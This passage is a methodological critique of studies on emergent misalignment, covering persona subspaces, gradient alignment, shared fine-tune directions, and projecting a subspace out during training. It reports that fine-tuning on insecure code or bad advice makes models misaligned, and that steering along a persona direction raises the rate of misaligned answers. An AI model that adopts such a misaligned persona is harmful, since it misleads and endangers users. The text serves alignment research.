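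Nadaf therefore measured containment, the share of the persona subspace that lies inside the style subspace. For each contrast, the top eight directions of the four domain subspaces form a shared core. The persona core overlaps the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097. Both values are below Nadaf's preset limit of 0.30, and about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. However, 0.182 is more than 100 times the chance value of 8/5,120, so the persona and style cores are still related.

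The 82% counts all eight directions equally, although some matter much more than others. Nadaf notes that only one or two of the eight principal cosines between the persona and style cores are appreciable. Since the eight squared cosines add up to 8 × 0.182, or 1.46, at least one persona direction probably lies mostly inside the style core. In each domain, the strongest persona direction holds 43% to 50% of the contrast's energy. If that is the direction shared with style, much of the persona contrast could be stylistic. Weighting the directions by energy would show whether much of the contrast is stylistic.

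Nadaf also runs a permutation test, but it adds little evidence. The test pools the four persona and four style subspaces, splits them at random into two groups of four and recomputes the containment. There are 70 splits, but swapping the two groups leaves the containment unchanged, so an exact p-value cannot be below 2/70 (about 0.029). The reported values, 0.015 for style and 0.009 for topic, are therefore too low. Even a correct small p-value would show only that the persona and style subspaces are not interchangeable. Nadaf relies on the preset limits instead.

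### The first training step

If fine-tuning uses an existing representation, its first step might already favour misaligned answers. To test this, Nadaf collected a misaligned and an aligned answer to each of 75 questions unrelated to the training data. The misalignment margin is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The table gives the average cosine between the gradient of this margin and the first Adam step when training on various texts.

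| Direction of the step | Cosine with the misalignment margin |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.0000029 |
| Insecure code, presented as teaching material | 0.0178 |
| Secure code | 0.0182 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code, answers shuffled among requests | 0.0316 |

With about ten billion trained parameters, the cosine of a random direction has a standard deviation of about 0.00001. The cosine for insecure code is therefore roughly 2,000 standard deviations above the isotropic null. The cosine for harmless chat is even higher, so by this baseline every kind of real text would count as training for misalignment. Nadaf does not establish what produces the shared level of about 0.02.

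The paired comparison removes that level. It uses the same insecure code with two different presentations and measures both steps against the same margin gradients. The two sets of cosines correlate at 0.99 across questions, so subtracting one from the other cancels nearly all the variation between questions. The remaining difference is 0.0014 (95% interval 0.0007 to 0.0021), about 7% of the shared level, and is positive for 69% of the questions. This is the only evidence in the table that the apparent intent behind the code matters.

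Even this comparison changes more than intent, because the teaching version contains different request text. A scrambled version of that text would be a useful control. Nadaf used this kind of control in a related test. A framing that made the bad code unsurprising reduced the first step's effect on the margin, while scrambled text of the same length reduced it only about a tenth as much. Each direction also comes from a single batch of 64 examples, so the interval covers variation between test questions but not between batches.

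The difference did not carry over to behaviour. A judge model rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

### Sharing across fine-tunes

Three public fine-tunes of the same model, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, shift its activations in similar directions. After removing a component that any set of shifts would share, Nadaf reports a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical directions. The simplest baseline is the typical cosine between random directions, which is 1/√5,120, or 0.014. Random adapters matched to the real ones give a higher baseline of 0.11.

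The two baselines differ because they randomise different things. The floor of 0.014 treats each shift as an independent isotropic draw. Random adapters have independent weights, but they act on the same activations, and the same later layers process whatever they add. Those layers amplify some directions more than others, which could make even unrelated disturbances look alike. The correction for the common component also leaves some correlation behind. Without the correction, the random adapters score 0.16, while the real fine-tunes stay at 0.90. (One appendix describes this null as resampled shifts instead of random adapters, so its construction is not entirely clear.)

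The similarity is 64 times the bare floor but only eight times the empirical null. That is still a large excess, but comparing against random adapters tests only for enrichment. Three fine-tunes on good advice might also shift activations in a common direction, because they would share a format, tone and training recipe. This control is hard to run because, as Nadaf notes, comparable sets of good financial and sports advice do not exist.

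In another of Nadaf's experiments, training on a mixture of bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 128 on average. A harmless mixture of the same size raised it by 115, so about 90% of the increase occurred without any bad content. However, the judge found 26.9% of answers misaligned after the bad mixture and only 1.0% after the harmless one.

### Where the weight updates lie

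The fine-tunes' weight updates lie in the persona subspace only slightly more than chance would predict. Combining the subspace's versions from three layers gives up to 12 output directions, which contain about 0.3% of each public update. If Nadaf's "Frobenius mass" means energy, the share expected by chance for an isotropic update is 12/5,120, or 0.23%.

Nadaf also built a second subspace, the "write core", from the strongest output directions of the three public updates. For a new fine-tune on reckless financial advice, 17.1% of the energy of the output-side LoRA matrices lay in this eight-dimensional subspace, about 110 times the 0.16% expected by chance. However, one of the three updates used to build the subspace also came from risky financial advice, and Altaf's control runs showed that even unrelated fine-tunes of the same model share output directions. Measuring a harmless fine-tune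 against the same subspace would show how much of the 17.1% is specific to bad advice.

Most of the misalignment did not depend on this part of the update. When Nadaf prevented the fine-tune from writing into the write core, the share of energy there fell to 0.08%, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The optimizer may have found other directions that worked equally well. Nadaf trained each version only once, and the judge did not score the random control's answers.

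Nadaf treats the persona subspace and the write core as two aspects of one structure, but acknowledges that this is an interpretation because no measurement compares them directly.

### Removing the subspace during training

The strongest evidence for relevance comes from blocking the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Nadaf projected the subspace out of the activations at three layers in every training pass. In separate runs, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write into the residual stream and projected the subspace out of their gradients instead. The right-hand column shows the share of answers on the training subject that were still bad in the same way as the training data.

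| Training run | Misaligned answers to other questions | Bad answers on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune | 27.7% | 90% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89% |
| Output matrices only, ordinary gradient | 26.7% | 80% |
| Output matrices only, persona part of gradient removed | 26.6% | 82% |
| Output matrices only, persona part of gradient kept | 11.5% | 51% |

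Misalignment also fell to zero with a second dataset, and it stayed near zero after a second pass through the data. The answers remained fluent, so the projection did not simply break the model.

The random control has the same dimension as the persona subspace and acts on the same layers, but Nadaf drew it only once. A single draw cannot give a p-value below 0.5 under the formula for simulated p-values. More draws would probably give the same result. A random four-dimensional subspace holds only about 0.08% of an activation's energy, and rarely more than 0.2%, so removing it is unlikely to change anything.

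That is also why the control is weak. Nadaf had checked beforehand that the model uses the persona subspace. Along at least one of its directions, the typical component was at least 5% of the activation's length, compared with about 1% for a random direction. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish the effect of removing this particular subspace from that of removing any heavily used directions. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment lacks a control matched on the share of activity removed. The style subspace would have been a convenient substitute, since it has the same dimension and comes from the same extraction procedure.

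The loss of the trained behaviour is harder to interpret. Nadaf had required the behaviour to fall by no more than five percentage points, and it fell by 90. Both columns of the table depend on the judge's alignment score, with a cutoff of 30 for unrelated questions and 50 for the trained subject, so anything that raises the scores on all questions lowers the rates in both columns. The projection may have removed a tendency towards misalignment, the ability to portray a bad character, or the ability to learn from this dataset at all. Nadaf did not run the available test of whether this model could still write bad characters on request.

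Another explanation is possible because Nadaf switches the projection off before testing. The original model's activations lean towards the cautious side of the persona subspace, so restoring that component could make the answers safer and hide bad behaviour that the model had learned in other directions. Testing the same model with the projection left on would check this.

Removing the persona part of the gradient may have failed because it only stops the trained matrices from writing directly into the subspace. Their other changes still alter the inputs to later layers, whose original weights can write into the subspace. The opposite intervention, keeping only the persona part (at most 12 of 5,120 output directions), gave 11.5% misaligned answers, compared with zero for the untouched model. So the persona part is sufficient for some misalignment but not necessary. Nadaf did not train within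 a random subspace of the same size, so other small subspaces might give similar results.

Two interventions on finished models add to the evidence. Removing the subspace from a public fine-tune during generation reduced misalignment from 27.9% to 17.7%, while removing a random subspace resulted in 28.2%. Adding the subspace's leading direction to the untouched model's activations produced misaligned answers, reaching 45.4% as the strength of the addition increased, while a random vector of the same length produced none. Isotropic vectors usually disturb a model less than realistic ones of the same length, so a style or sentiment direction would be a stricter control here too.

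### A partial replication with stricter baselines

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied 7- and 32-billion-parameter models from the same Qwen2.5 family. Their persona direction is the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, so it is computed from the model after fine-tuning rather than before.

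Drake and Eberstadt corrected for anisotropy by whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. Whitening reduced the cosine between the directions from financial and sports fine-tunes from 0.57 to 0.04. The six pairs among four kinds of training data had whitened cosines between 0.03 and 0.27, all above the values for directions unrelated to misalignment. Directions from repeated insecure-code runs had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, which they treat as the ceiling. They conclude that the directions are only partly shared.

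Nadaf's similarity of 0.90 does not contradict this, because it compares the overall shifts caused by fine-tuning, without whitening. According to Nadaf, Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that different misaligned fine-tunes had cosine similarities above 0.8 in nearly every layer. The same caution applies to that result. Whitening, like a covariance-shaped null, may also remove some of the real effect.

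Drake and Eberstadt also compared the updates with those from a control fine-tune. In the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, LoRA updates from insecure code had 3.7 times the isotropic chance energy along the persona direction. Updates from secure code had 1.7 times, so the insecure content roughly doubled the energy. With 5,120 dimensions, 3.7 times chance is only about 0.07% of the update's energy, though they describe the update as strongly concentrated on this direction. They also derived the direction from LoRA models trained on insecure code, which favours that group. When they used a persona vector built without any misaligned fine-tune, every group had between 1.0 and 1.5 times the chance energy, and the pattern they had predicted did not appear.

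Their interventions support a causal role for the persona direction in misalignment. Removing a model's own persona direction as it generated answers lowered misalignment from about 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction, or the persona direction from a different kind of training data, did not have this effect. The second comparison is particularly useful because it tests whether one persona direction can replace another. Adding the direction to a model that shared only pretraining with the source model produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of equal length. A sentiment direction, also of equal length, produced 0.4% in one run.

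The closest replication of Nadaf's main experiment removed a persona direction during LoRA training on insecure code. Nadaf reports that misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when removing a random direction, and that the model kept its narrow coding behaviour. This suggests that a model can still learn its training data when a persona direction is blocked, although the reduction in misalignment was also less complete.

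In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, steering activations away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice had the opposite effect. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the larger model and from 24% to 50% in the smaller one, but stayed at or below the original rate with random controls. Nadaf attributes the difference to the operation, since projection sets the persona component to zero, while steering makes it strongly negative and the optimizer may overcompensate.

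### Other evidence of shared structure

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) makes a related claim about attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. It ranks heads by how much their fine-tuned outputs contribute to a misalignment direction, and three of the top five are the same in every fine-tune tested. In a model with 1,000 heads, two random lists of five would share only 0.025 heads on average, so three is far above chance. But some heads may write strongly into the residual stream after any fine-tuning, which a baseline of rankings from benign fine-tunes would reveal.

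*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares the activation shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes on training prompts with those on unrelated test prompts, and finds moderate to high subspace overlap. This might explain why narrow training affects unrelated answers. However, earlier measurements on other behaviours showed that most of what a LoRA update adds to a layer's output can be the same for all inputs, so a harmless fine-tune might give a similar overlap.

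The measure of behaviour can also make fine-tunes look more alike than they are. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets with matched benign controls, scoring eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. Models with similar overall misalignment rates often had very different profiles across these behaviours. The paper also tracked capability, coherence and refusals, which would help show what Nadaf's projection removed.

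All of Nadaf's results come from one model, and emergent misalignment varies widely across models and random seeds. Nadaf cites a replication attempt that found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models. Drake and Eberstadt found that LoRA training on insecure code produced it in the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model with four of five random seeds. With the fifth seed, the insecure-code and secure-code models both gave misaligned answers 0.12% of the time.
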